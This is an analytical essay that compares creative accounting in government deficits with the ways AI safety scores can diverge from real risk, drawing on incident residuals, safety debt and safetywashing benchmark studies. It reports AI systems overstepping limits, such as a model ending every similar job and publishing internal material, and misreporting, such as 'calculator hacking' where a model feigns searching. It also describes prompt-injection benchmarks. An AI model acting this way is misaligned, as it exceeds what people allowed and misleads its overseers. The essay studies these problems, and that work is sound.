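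Innocent causes such as currency movements should roughly cancel out over the years, so economists worry most about adjustments that stay positive. Alt, Lassen and Wehner (2014), in the appendix to *It Isn't Just About Greece*, cite warnings from the European Commission and the IMF that large and persistent adjustments may be a sign of badly recorded deficits. They also cite an IMF finding that debt grew by more than the accumulated deficits in 29 of 34 advanced economies between 1980 and 2010. It seems unlikely that all 29 were cheating, so a positive total is not enough to prove that a government was.

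### Did the European rules cause gaming?

In a 2006 study of 15 EU countries, Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff used data from 1980 to 2003 to test whether governments changed their behaviour after the EU limited deficits. If stock-flow adjustments came only from accidents of timing and exchange rates, they should have little to do with the size of the deficit, with or without a limit. Von Hagen and Wolff found that after the EU introduced its rules, governments systematically used these adjustments to lower their reported deficits. The tendency was strongest for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when real cuts are most painful. Hodges also reports from the study that countries whose debt was growing by more than 3% of GDP used adjustments to manage their deficits, while countries with surpluses tended to buy assets instead of paying off debt.

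The pattern appeared when the rules did, and in the countries under most pressure, which is decent evidence that the limit mattered. It doesn't show which adjustments were accounting devices. Fifteen countries is also a small sample. A wave of privatisations and the arrival of the euro in the same years could also have affected the adjustments.

Alt, Lassen and Wehner asked why some governments responded to the rules with more gimmicks than others. They built on Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti's theoretical result that a fiscal rule produces more real adjustment when the budget is more transparent. When outsiders can see little of the budget, a government can satisfy the rule with gimmicks instead. Using EU data for 1990 to 2007, they took the stock-flow adjustment as their measure of gimmickry and tested how it varied with fiscal rules, elections and economic conditions at different levels of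 budget transparency. They concluded that election incentives and EU rules led to creative accounting where transparency was low, and that the problem extended well beyond Greece.

The transparency measure is probably the weakest part of the study by Alt and colleagues. It rests on the Open Budget Index, a 92-item survey of which budget documents a government publishes. The index covered only about half of the EU's members and began in 2006, near the end of the period studied. Alt and colleagues treated transparency as nearly constant over time and estimated the missing scores from other indices. The choice of estimation method greatly changes some countries' scores. Cyprus scores 0.46 with one method, the lowest of all, and 0.67 with another, about the middle.

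A more direct approach is to count the devices. Alt and colleagues cite a study by Vincent Koen and Paul van den Noord that identified 206 one-off measures, creative accounting operations and classification errors in 15 EU countries between 1993 and 2003. Greece accounted for about a quarter of them and Italy for about a sixth. The estimated effect on the deficit averaged about 2% of GDP a year in Greece and two-thirds of a percent in Italy and Portugal, which is large relative to a limit of 3%. But a count includes only the devices somebody has found, and once statisticians correct a misclassified transaction, the error disappears from the data that later researchers use.

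Governments can also substitute one device for another. Alt and colleagues mention research on American states, which have to balance their budgets, showing that states that sold more assets tended to use less accounting discretion. Blocking one device may therefore help less than its past use suggests.

### How much of the adjustment is suspicious?

Most of these studies measured the adjustment as a leftover. Seiferling (2013), in *Stock-Flow Adjustments, Government's Integrated Balance Sheet and Fiscal Transparency*, objected that countries with good enough records can identify what it contains, which is purchases and sales of financial assets, changes in market value, and a few other items. He found 22 countries that reported all of these to the IMF, subtracted them from the adjustment, and examined what remained.

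| Country | Average adjustment, % of GDP a year | After subtracting the known items |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 17.8 | 0.3 |
| Finland | 3.8 | 0.1 |
| Greece | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| United Kingdom | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Portugal | 0.6 | 0.7 |

Norway's adjustment is by far the largest, and nearly all of it comes from the government's purchases of financial assets. Treating the adjustment as a measure of gimmickry would make Norway the worst offender in the group. Excluding these purchases hardly changes Portugal's adjustment, though that adjustment is too small and variable to distinguish from zero.

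An earlier IMF study by Anke Weber, covering 163 countries, had found larger adjustments in less transparent countries. Seiferling found the same relationship in the ordinary adjustment among his own countries (excluding Norway), but it disappeared after he subtracted the known asset purchases and valuation changes. He concludes that the explanation must lie somewhere in those items, not that the earlier research was wrong.

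That reservation is significant because governments hide some spending in asset purchases. In the railway example above, the purchase of shares would appear in the records, Seiferling's method would subtract it, and the remainder would be zero. The remainder would be zero even if the shares were worth less than the government paid, because it only tests whether the accounts are consistent with one another. His sample is also limited to governments willing to report a full financial balance sheet, which presumably have less to hide than most. So the ordinary adjustment probably exaggerates gaming, and Seiferling's remainder could miss a good deal of it.

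### Looking for invented numbers

Another method looks at the digits themselves. In many collections of real-world figures, the first digit is 1 far more often than 9. Benford's law gives the expected share of each first digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

This comes to 30.1% for 1 and 4.6% for 9. One reason is that a quantity growing at a steady rate spends much longer with a first digit of 1 than 9, because it has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11% to get from 900 to 1,000. People who make up numbers tend to spread the digits more evenly.

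In 2011, Bernhard Rauch and three co-authors applied Benford's law to economic data that the 27 EU countries had reported to Eurostat, the EU's statistical agency, for 1999 to 2009. For each country, they measured how far the first digits departed from the shares expected under the law. Among the euro countries, Greece's data departed furthest.

The result is striking but should be discounted somewhat, because one country has to come last in any ranking. Greece's misreporting was also notorious by 2011, so the test agreed with what people already knew rather than predicting anything. The test is also unlikely to detect a few well-chosen changes. If a government altered five figures out of 150, the share starting with 1 would move by at most 3.3 percentage points, which is less than the typical random variation of 3.7 points in a sample of that size. Honest data can also depart from Benford's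 law, for example when many of the figures fall within a narrow range.

A Benford test can find only numbers that somebody invented or altered, which limits its use against accounting devices. When Portugal took over €2.8 billion of pension liabilities, for example, the transaction and the amount were both real. A government that relies entirely on such devices could pass the test every year. The test is best used to help auditors decide where to look first.

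### Irwin's remedies and their limits

Irwin doesn't think anyone can eliminate accounting devices. To reduce their use, or at least expose them quickly, he suggests that governments publish fuller accounts, that statisticians be independent of the politicians whose deficits they measure, and that analysts follow more than one indicator.

Fuller accounts move items from $A^*$ and $L^*$ onto the balance sheet. If the accounts had recognised the pension promise of 11, the takeover would have raised the reported deficit by 1, and the government would have had no reason to want it. But different accounting systems recognise different things, so each remains open to different devices. The examples below illustrate Irwin's progression from cash accounts to fuller ones.

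| Accounts | A device they expose | A device that still works |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | – | Paying December's bills in January |
| Modified accrual (adds unpaid bills and simple financial assets) | Paying December's bills in January | Pension takeover |
| Full accrual (adds buildings and pension promises) | Pension takeover | Giving up future taxes for tax today |
| Extended (adds all future cash flows) | Giving up future taxes for tax today | Optimistic estimates |

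CRFB describes a 2010 US law that gave up future taxes by letting more people move their savings into a type of retirement account in which the government taxes deposits but not withdrawals. Revenue rose within the ten-year budget period and would fall afterwards. Full accrual accounts wouldn't show this loss, because they don't count the power to tax future withdrawals as an asset.

The extended accounts would in principle expose every device, but someone has to value payments due decades from now. Suppose the pension promise in the earlier example is a single payment of 17.1 due in 15 years. It is worth 11 today at an interest rate of 3%, but 8.9 at 4.5%. A finance ministry that can choose the rate can therefore report a gain of 1.1 instead of a loss of 1.

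This already happens with less ambitious accounts. Hodges cites a study of English hospital trusts, which were supposed to break even under accrual accounting. After discretionary adjustments, such as provisions for future costs, 71.7% of the trusts reported a result within 0.5% of break-even. The researchers estimated that only 4.3% would have been that close without the adjustments. That estimate depends on their model of a normal adjustment, but it would have to be very far off for the trusts' discretion not to matter.

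Somebody has to choose the interest rates and decide whether a payment to a state railway is a subsidy or an investment, which is part of the case for independent statisticians. Alt and colleagues cite a study of Eurostat's rulings under the Stability and Growth Pact, which found that the rulings consistently revised deficits upwards. Honest mistakes should have led to some downward revisions too, although Eurostat may examine flattering figures more closely than unflattering ones. Deficits from the year before an election were also more likely to need an upward revision later.

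Comparing several indicators doesn't require any one of them to be right. The United States publishes both a mainly cash-based deficit and an accrual measure. The GAO, the audit office of Congress, explains that the accrual measure includes pensions and health care that federal workers have earned but won't receive for years. In the pension takeover, the cash measure would improve by 10 and the accrual measure would worsen by 1, and a gap that large should prompt questions. But the comparison can't reveal costs that both measures leave out. According to *Measuring the Deficit*, neither American figure is meant to capture the expected future cost of Social Security and Medicare, the country's main programmes for older people.

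Irwin (2016), in *Dispelling Fiscal Illusions*, examined 28 advanced economies from 2003 onwards and found that many more governments now recognised unpaid bills and simple financial assets, but that they had done much less about civil-service pensions. Governments seem to have started with the items that were easiest to recognise, which leaves some of their largest obligations off the balance sheet.

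Coverage was thinner outside the rich countries. *Trends in Fiscal Transparency* (Wang, Irwin and Murara, 2015) scored 186 countries on how much of their finances they reported to the IMF between 2003 and 2013. It found gradual improvement, but most countries' reports remained far from comprehensive. The scores don't measure accuracy. For 2011 to 2013, for example, Greece and Germany both scored 50 out of 100, and El Salvador scored 100. The IMF (2018) found that most governments still didn't publish a full account of what the public sector owned and owed.

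## Applying the government accounting comparison to AI safety

The case for expecting similar devices in AI safety reports has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reported figure covers only the items that the reporting rules recognise.
2. Important decisions depend on the figure.
3. The organisation reporting the figure can move items out of the recognised set.
4. So the figure can improve while the whole gets worse.

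The comparison with government accounting is an argument by analogy, not an established result. The closest published work borrows from other kinds of accounting. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes standards for counting the money and computing power used to develop a model. Some laws apply only above a set amount, and loose counting rules would let developers game that threshold. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk lessons from trading*, an essay by a former trader, compares AI companies with bank trading desks before 2008.

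The conclusion is also modest. It claims only that the figure can mislead, and how often it does is a question for evidence.

### Do the premises hold for safety scores?

The first premise holds easily, since a safety score covers only what somebody tested. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, go further and argue that safety isn't a single quantity belonging to a model at all. It depends on the tools, permissions, memory and human checks around the model, so a good result on a narrow test says little about the whole. (Theirs is a perspective article, with no new measurements.)

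Omissions from an AI safety evaluation are harder to list than omissions from a government's accounts. An accountant who leaves out a pension promise knows it exists because it is written in a contract, but an evaluator may not know that a danger exists. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that is very worried about advanced AI, argued that companies should estimate the chance that they will fail to anticipate a dangerous capability or to notice that a model has one. It reviewed five public frameworks and found almost no attempts to do this.

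The frameworks that METR surveyed show that the second premise is mostly true. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria, add that new legislation increasingly builds these frameworks into reporting requirements. But Greece couldn't change the 3% deficit limit on its own, while an AI company usually writes its own thresholds and can revise them, so it has less need to disguise its scores. If the comparison is right, we should expect companies to disguise their scores more as legislators and regulators take over setting the limits.

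The third premise needs the most adjustment. A developer can influence what its tests cover, for example by launching a new product under an old evaluation. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the newsletter Model Republic, reports a possible case. When Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini models, a spokesperson said that it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the newsletter inferred that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. That inference may be correct but is unproven, and Google's additional tests may have been adequate.

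Risk usually moves outside what an AI developer tests without anyone deliberately moving it, unlike in a pension takeover, which two parties sign on a specific date. For example, customers may start using a chatbot to run their accounts. The developer then has to notice the change and decide whether to test for it, and the incentive problem arises at that decision.

There is good evidence that scores and risk can diverge in the way the conclusion describes. In April 2026, Anthropic published its test results for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected partners. Attempts to misuse the model succeeded less than half as often as with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, and behaviours related to deception also fell by more than half. On every assessment that isolated the model's tendencies, it appeared to pose less risk than other recent models. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment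 Risk Update* (2026) put the overall risk of the model acting harmfully on its own at "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The explanation was that Mythos Preview was more capable and people used it more autonomously. In the exposure sum, the failure rate $f$ fell but the severity $s$ and the use $n$ rose. If a model fails half as often and each failure does three times the damage, exposure rises by 50% even with no increase in use. This wasn't gaming, since Anthropic reported the divergence itself and nothing suggests that using the scores to make decisions caused it. The overall risk level is also a judgement rather than a measurement, but a reader who saw only the test results would have wrongly concluded that risk had fallen.

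### AI safety debt

Wallich and Douglas (2026) propose keeping track of what the tests leave out as "AI safety debt". They base the idea on technical debt in software, not on government accounts. Technical debt is the extra work that a shortcut creates later. A team that releases untidy code saves time now, but it will eventually have to do the postponed work (the principal), and until then every change to the code takes longer (the interest).

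*On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) also extends the idea of technical debt from software to AI, describing AI technical debt as hidden costs from poor decisions in design, development or deployment. It argues that this debt is harder to detect than ordinary technical debt, partly because the data a system receives in use can drift away from the data its builders used. It also argues that researchers have rarely studied how the debt erodes safety.

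Wallich and Douglas's account has three parts: principal, interest and exposure. By analogy with software, the principal would be the safety work still to do, and the interest would be the extra work that builds up during the delay. The basic software metaphor doesn't include exposure, but a safety version needs to, because harm can occur before anyone does the work.

They record each debt on a card and give the example of a chatbot that becomes an agent. The card below is an invented illustration, not their template. It concerns a company whose chatbot used to answer billing questions and can now issue refunds and delete accounts.

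| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The model can issue refunds and delete accounts |
| Existing tests | Refusal of harmful requests in chat |
| Principal | Six weeks to build and run tests of the new actions |
| Interest | One more week for each tool added before then |
| Exposure | 20,000 refunds and 500 deletions a month, error rate unknown |
| Time until harm | Refund: 24 hours, when the payment leaves the bank. Deletion: immediate |
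| Detection and response | Staff read the logs daily and need two hours to stop the agent |

The last two rows apply Wallich and Douglas's rule that harm is containable only if it comes more slowly than detection and response together:

$$T_{\text{harm}} > T_{\text{detection}} + T_{\text{response}}$$

A wrong refund could go unnoticed for 24 hours, and stopping it takes another two, so the money may be gone. An automatic check every hour would cut the total to three hours, which is soon enough to contain the error. Monitoring doesn't help with deletions, because they take effect at once. The company would have to require human approval or delay the harm by keeping deleted accounts for a week.

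Two incidents that Anthropic reported illustrate the difference. A researcher asked an early version of Mythos Preview to end one evaluation job, and the model ended every similar job that colleagues were running. Another early version published internal material on a public website while preparing it for a colleague. Reviewing logs afterwards can reveal such actions but can't undo them, which is a reason to block risky actions. The rule is only a minimum requirement, because a company can respond in time but badly. A company also can't know how long it would take to detect a kind of failure that it has never detected.

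In software, a programmer who takes a shortcut usually knows it and has no reason to hide it from the team, so the main task is to record the debt before everyone forgets it. A finance minister near the deficit limit, however, would prefer that the debt go unrecorded. The debt card is therefore a sensible tool for a developer that wants to know its own gaps, but the software metaphor doesn't explain why a developer might prefer not to look for them.

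### Where the comparison with government accounts fails

Governments can add the cost of a pension promise to the cost of a road contract because both are amounts of money. AI safety has no comparable unit for a leaked password, bad advice to a suicidal teenager and a small chance of an engineered epidemic. Bank regulators partly solve a similar problem by giving each asset a risk weight and making the bank hold capital in proportion. But the result is still an amount of money, and the weights draw on long records of loan defaults. Without a common unit, nobody can say whether a better refusal rate makes up for an untested agent, and reasonable people could disagree about whether total exposure rose.

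The stock-flow adjustment also relies on an accounting identity, so an analyst can calculate it by subtracting the published deficit from the published change in debt. A safety score has no such link to the total harm from a model. An analyst could define total harm as the harm the tests predicted plus the rest, but could not calculate the rest by subtraction, because there is no measure of total harm equivalent to the debt figure.

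A pension also falls due whether or not anybody recorded the promise, whereas an untested danger may never cause harm, because no attacker finds it or the developer retires the model first. The word "debt" is therefore somewhat misleading, since the danger is more like a claim that an insurer may or may not have to pay. This uncertainty also makes a period without harm hard to interpret. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe each year has about a 99% chance of going ten years without one.

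Hidden government debts eventually cost taxpayers and lenders money, and lenders have the motive and the money to investigate. By contrast, many people harmed by AI have no dealings with its developer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared AI incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to investors in American securities filings. In two incidents from November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. The filings of Alphabet, Google's parent company, covered the first type of risk but not the second. Across all the matched incidents, companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to news or elections. Investors are the closest equivalent AI companies have to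 a government's lenders, and they seem to hear mostly about risks to themselves.

Finally, an untested weakness in a model can cause more harm once somebody discovers it, unlike an unrecorded pension, because attackers look for weaknesses and share what they find. A failure rate measured under ordinary use may therefore be far too low once people start trying to cause failures. Disclosure is also a problem, because a complete public list of untested areas would help attackers.

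Because of these differences, a careful reader cannot calculate the hidden part of a safety report as they could with a set of accounts. Readers can still apply the advice to ask which items the figure excludes and who benefits from excluding them.

### Incidents that the scores did not predict

Although there is no identity, incidents can serve as a rough substitute for the debt figure. If a safety score is a good guide to exposure, it should imply roughly how many failures will occur in use. The surplus is an unexplained residual:

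$$\text{unexplained incidents} = \text{observed incidents} - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{tested}} n_i \hat f_i$$

where $\hat f_i$ is the failure rate that the test predicted for setting $i$ and $n_i$ is the amount of use there. In the worked example at the start, the chat test predicted 2,000 failures in the second period and 26,000 occurred. The residual of 24,000 would have pointed to the untested agents.

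OpenAI has built something close to this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. An automated grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, which gave a predicted rate for each. After release, they ran the same grader on real conversations with the new model. The research covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before looking at the results, although it had updated the method after the model's release.

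Predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this overstates the simulation's accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall. The simulation was more useful when rates changed. Among the kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models had handled badly, did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The number of cases is small, but this is worrying for anyone who treats such a test score as a sign that a model has become safer in use.

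The prediction was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and found 35.2, a residual of 335 cases per million replies.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the errors, much as Seiferling broke down the stock-flow adjustment. They had GPT-5.4 redo its own conversations in the simulator, so that any difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulator. They also compared predictions from the old model's conversations with predictions from the new one's, to measure the effect of changes in use. Most of the largest errors came from the simulator. With a perfect simulator, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A large residual can therefore have a technical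 cause rather than being a sign of gaming.

A small residual can be misleading too. If the grader can't detect some kind of failure, the predicted and observed rates will both be zero, and so will the residual, just as the stock-flow adjustment can miss a pension takeover. To guard against this, Williams and colleagues searched separately for new kinds of misbehaviour after release, and found none for GPT-5.4. But their main comparison left out business customers, outside developers and the coding agent Codex, where many of the more consequential actions presumably take place. It is also likely to miss rare disasters, because a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

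Nobody made such a forecast of the number of incidents at Anthropic, so no residual can be calculated, but their severity was clearly a surprise. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for dangerous tendencies for 24 hours before letting its staff use it as an agent, and found no sign of coherent harmful goals. A few dozen significant incidents followed, nearly all involving early versions. The tests had missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only in monitored use, partly because long sessions on networked computers are hard to imitate in automated tests.

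To calculate a residual routinely, an outsider would need the developer's predicted failure rate for each setting, fixed before release, and the amount of use in each. They would also need incident records that give the model version, setting and severity, and the share of failures that the monitoring catches. In the worked example, the residual is 24,000 for a developer that catches every failure, 11,000 for one that catches half, and 600 for one that catches a tenth, so the developer that catches the fewest failures looks best. A developer could estimate the share it catches by planting known failures in its logs and counting how many the monitors find.

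Almost none of this is public. Outsiders can still attempt the prediction. When Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot queries, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still informative. But only the developer can check the prediction against what happened after release.

Public incident databases offer a cruder version. Allmendinger and colleagues examined 1,901 incidents for which the company had filed reports both before and after. When risks were sorted into 24 types, half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company disclosed neither before the incident nor in its next report. This residual fell to 42% with seven broad groups, and to 26% when a warning about any AI harm counted as disclosure of every harm. The companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. The residual is for legal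 disclosures rather than safety scores, and the databases depend largely on what journalists notice.

As with stock-flow adjustments, a positive residual wouldn't prove gaming, because new uses, better monitoring and a burst of press attention would also increase it. The evidence would be stronger if the residual stayed positive for years, grew after releases began to depend on the score, and was largest for models close to a threshold. Von Hagen and Wolff found roughly this pattern after the EU introduced its deficit rules. A similar study of frontier developers would have much less data because there are only a handful of them.

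### Can a developer game the register of gaps?

A register of debts is itself a report, so Goodhart's law should apply to it. If a regulator rewards short registers, a developer can stop looking for gaps or merge ten of them into one entry. If the regulator rewards long registers, the developer can hide an important gap among trivial ones.

Company disclosures suggest that this is a serious problem. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) used language models to classify AI disclosures in 9,821 annual reports by UK companies. Mentions of AI risk grew quickly, but most of the growth came from text without any specific mechanism, control or target. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports contained a substantive mention. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that companies that disclosed cyber risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the disclosures were informative to investors.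 The link weakened after the American securities regulator issued guidance on cyber risk disclosure in 2011 and companies began to disclose these risks whether or not they were particularly exposed.

The best defence is probably to make the entries specific enough to be proved wrong. An entry such as "We have not tested refunds above €500, and will do so by March" gives an auditor something to check, whereas "Our agents may behave unexpectedly" covers every possible incident and commits the developer to nothing. The unexplained residual would help, because an incident that falls under no entry counts against the register, provided the auditor refuses to match incidents to vague entries. The developer would then have to game both the register and the incident records, which is harder but still possible for a company that controls both.

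One aim of Casper and colleagues' accounting standards is to avoid discouraging responsible work on risk, and the same concern applies to debt cards. If listing a gap delays a release while overlooking it has no consequences, the most diligent developers will be at the greatest disadvantage. A regulator could reverse this by penalising incidents from unlisted gaps more heavily than those from listed ones.

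Specific entries are also the most useful to attackers, which justifies keeping some of them private but could become an excuse for withholding them all. Anthropic faced the same problem with its risk report on Mythos Preview. It removed some passages from the public version, made them available to its technical staff, and promised to show them to some external reviewers and ask whether the removals were appropriate. A register could work the same way, but the public would then depend on reviewers the developer had chosen.

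## Safety scores that rise because the model is more capable

A safety score can mislead if it improved only because the new model is better at nearly everything. A model that knows more facts, for example, will do better on a test of truthfulness even if nobody at the company worked on truthfulness. Safetywashing means presenting such a gain in general capability as a gain in safety.

The capability gain may still make people safer. If a medical chatbot misreads one dosage question in 100 and its more capable successor misreads one in 500, patients are safer and the developer can truthfully say so. It would be safetywashing to credit the safety team with the lower error rate, or to present it as a sign that the successor is safer in other ways, such as refusing to help a poisoner. It would also be gaming if the developer put dosage questions in its safety report because any larger model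 was bound to do well on them, and overall exposure to harm didn't fall.

### The capability-correlation test

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for benchmarks that invite safetywashing. The paper applied the test to 26 chat models and, separately, to 27 base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as chatbots.

The researchers first collected each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks, which cover subjects such as school mathematics, medical exams and common-sense reasoning. They put the scores in a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1, so that no benchmark would count for more just because its scores were more spread out.

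They then reduced the table to one capability score per model with principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. If $B$ is the rescaled table and the weights $w_j$ are its first principal component, the score of model $i$ is

$$\text{capability}_i = \sum_j B_{ij}\, w_j$$

This single number explained 70.8% of the variance in benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models, so a model that does well on one of the 12 benchmarks tends to do well on the rest.

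Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with a higher rank always meaning safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For $n$ models without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models come in the same order in both rankings, $\rho$ is 1. If two neighbours swap places, it is 0.9, and if one ranking reverses the other, it is −1.

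Among chat models, the 12 capability benchmarks have correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 with the capability score they contribute to. A safety benchmark in that range therefore follows capability about as closely as a capability benchmark does. Ren and colleagues treat correlations below 0.4 as low. Ranking the models by the computing power used to train them gave similar results for most benchmarks.

### Which benchmarks follow capability

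About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with model capability. The table gives some of the results for chat models. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training.

| Benchmark | What a good score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA (multiple choice) | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
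| MT-Bench | Gives the kind of answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists the jailbreaks | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

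QuALITY is on the list because researchers have used it to study how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI both concern morality but correlate with capability in opposite directions. Ren and colleagues suggest this may be because ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI tests how it acts. They warn against relying on this explanation, since arguments about what a benchmark should measure often failed to predict the correlations.

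Two ways of scoring the same quality can also give very different results. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, can be split into two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the model's accuracy at each level of confidence and a lower score is better. Take a model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time, and another that is always 90% confident and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.09, so the second looks much better only because it is more accurate. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, and the calibration error on its own had one of 0.20.

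Some published safety claims rely on BBQ, a benchmark for social bias whose scores can rise because a model reasons better. Some of its questions are ambiguous. One mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons poorly. Other questions, used as a comparison, contain enough information to answer, and scores on these had a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting this kind of result as a safety metric anyway. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases, although models' rankings on it resemble their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests.

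All of this can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Ren and colleagues point out that work by safety teams tends to count as safety research by default, that companies want to look responsible, and that researchers describe their projects in terms that will help them win grants.

### Is a gain from capability still a gain?

One objection is that a safety gain is still real when it comes from capability. If stronger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users hold fewer false beliefs, whether the cause was a truthfulness project or a bigger training run. And the correlation doesn't prove that capability caused the gain. Companies that spend the most on training may also spend the most on safety, which would raise both capability and safety scores.

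Ren and colleagues accept that many safety properties improve as models become more capable, but they argue that safety researchers should work on the problems that greater capability won't solve. They also argue that overall risk may not fall even if some properties improve, because a model that knows more is also more useful to someone building a weapon.

The first reply is persuasive as advice on research priorities, but it doesn't show that any particular gain isn't real. The second shows that a better truthfulness score can't prove that exposure fell, since failures may become more severe elsewhere, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. But it doesn't show that exposure rose. WMDP tests knowledge, so it is close to a capability benchmark with the sign reversed, and safeguards may stop a model from sharing what it knows.

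A milder remedy would be to keep the benchmarks that correlate highly with capability but use them only to compare safety methods on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this norm would last. Image recognition researchers once proposed robustness measures that controlled for capability, but later papers gradually returned to measures that didn't.

### What the test detects and misses

The test identifies benchmarks on which differences between models mostly follow capability, but not why a particular model's score improved. To investigate that, an analyst could compare the model's score with the score its capability predicts. If each extra point of capability usually goes with 3 points on a truthfulness test, a new model that gains 2 points of capability would be expected to gain 6 on truthfulness. If it gains 7, only the extra point might be due to safety work, and that point could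 be noise.

A benchmark can have a low correlation with capability and still be poor. One that gave every model a random score would have a low correlation. A benchmark whose questions had leaked to some developers might too, because training on leaked questions can raise a weak model's score as well as a strong one's.

The result also depends on which models the researchers include. All 26 chat models were openly downloadable and dated from 2024 or earlier. Eight were from one family, Qwen 1.5, so the sample amounts to fewer than 26 independent observations. In a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks (48 after exclusions), Desai and colleagues found broadly similar results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more strongly related to capability, positively or negatively, than to other benchmarks with the same label. But among the reasoning, comprehension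 and refusal benchmarks, scoring method predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as subject did. Some high correlations with capability may therefore reflect a shared format, such as multiple choice.

Safety benchmarks that don't track capability don't all measure the same quality. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' data for nine benchmarks that seemed resistant to safetywashing. Many were only very weakly correlated with one another, and only the three jailbreak tests clearly agreed. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and general capability. It measured capability with LMArena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers. A year earlier, Ren and colleagues had classified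 the same leaderboard as a test of alignment, with a capability correlation of 0.62.

### The July 2026 audit of agent-safety benchmarks

Developers choosing a model for an agent may compare the candidates on a single safety score. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, examined whether four agent-safety benchmarks are fit for that purpose. They asked:

1. Do the benchmarks rank the same models in the same order?
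2. How closely do the scores follow general knowledge?
3. After adjusting for knowledge, do the scores predict anything else about a model?
4. Can a headline score reward a model that doesn't distinguish safe from unsafe at all?

They used up to 22 models from nine organisations, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Models with usable results |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Label 571 records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe | 21 |
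| InjecAgent | Ignore an attacker's instructions hidden in the output of its tools (300 cases) | 22 |
| AgentHarm | Respond to 44 harmful tasks that take several steps | 19 |
| AgentDojo | Ignore hidden instructions while working in a simulated office chat (100 cases) | 5 |

Eighteen models had results on the first three benchmarks, and their rankings differed widely between benchmarks. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm but last at recognising safe records in R-Judge, labelling only 4% of them correctly. Wang and colleagues stress that this difference doesn't invalidate either benchmark, because they test different behaviour. But a developer's choice of benchmark can decide which model looks safest.

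These two rankings had seemed opposed when only seven models were compared, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

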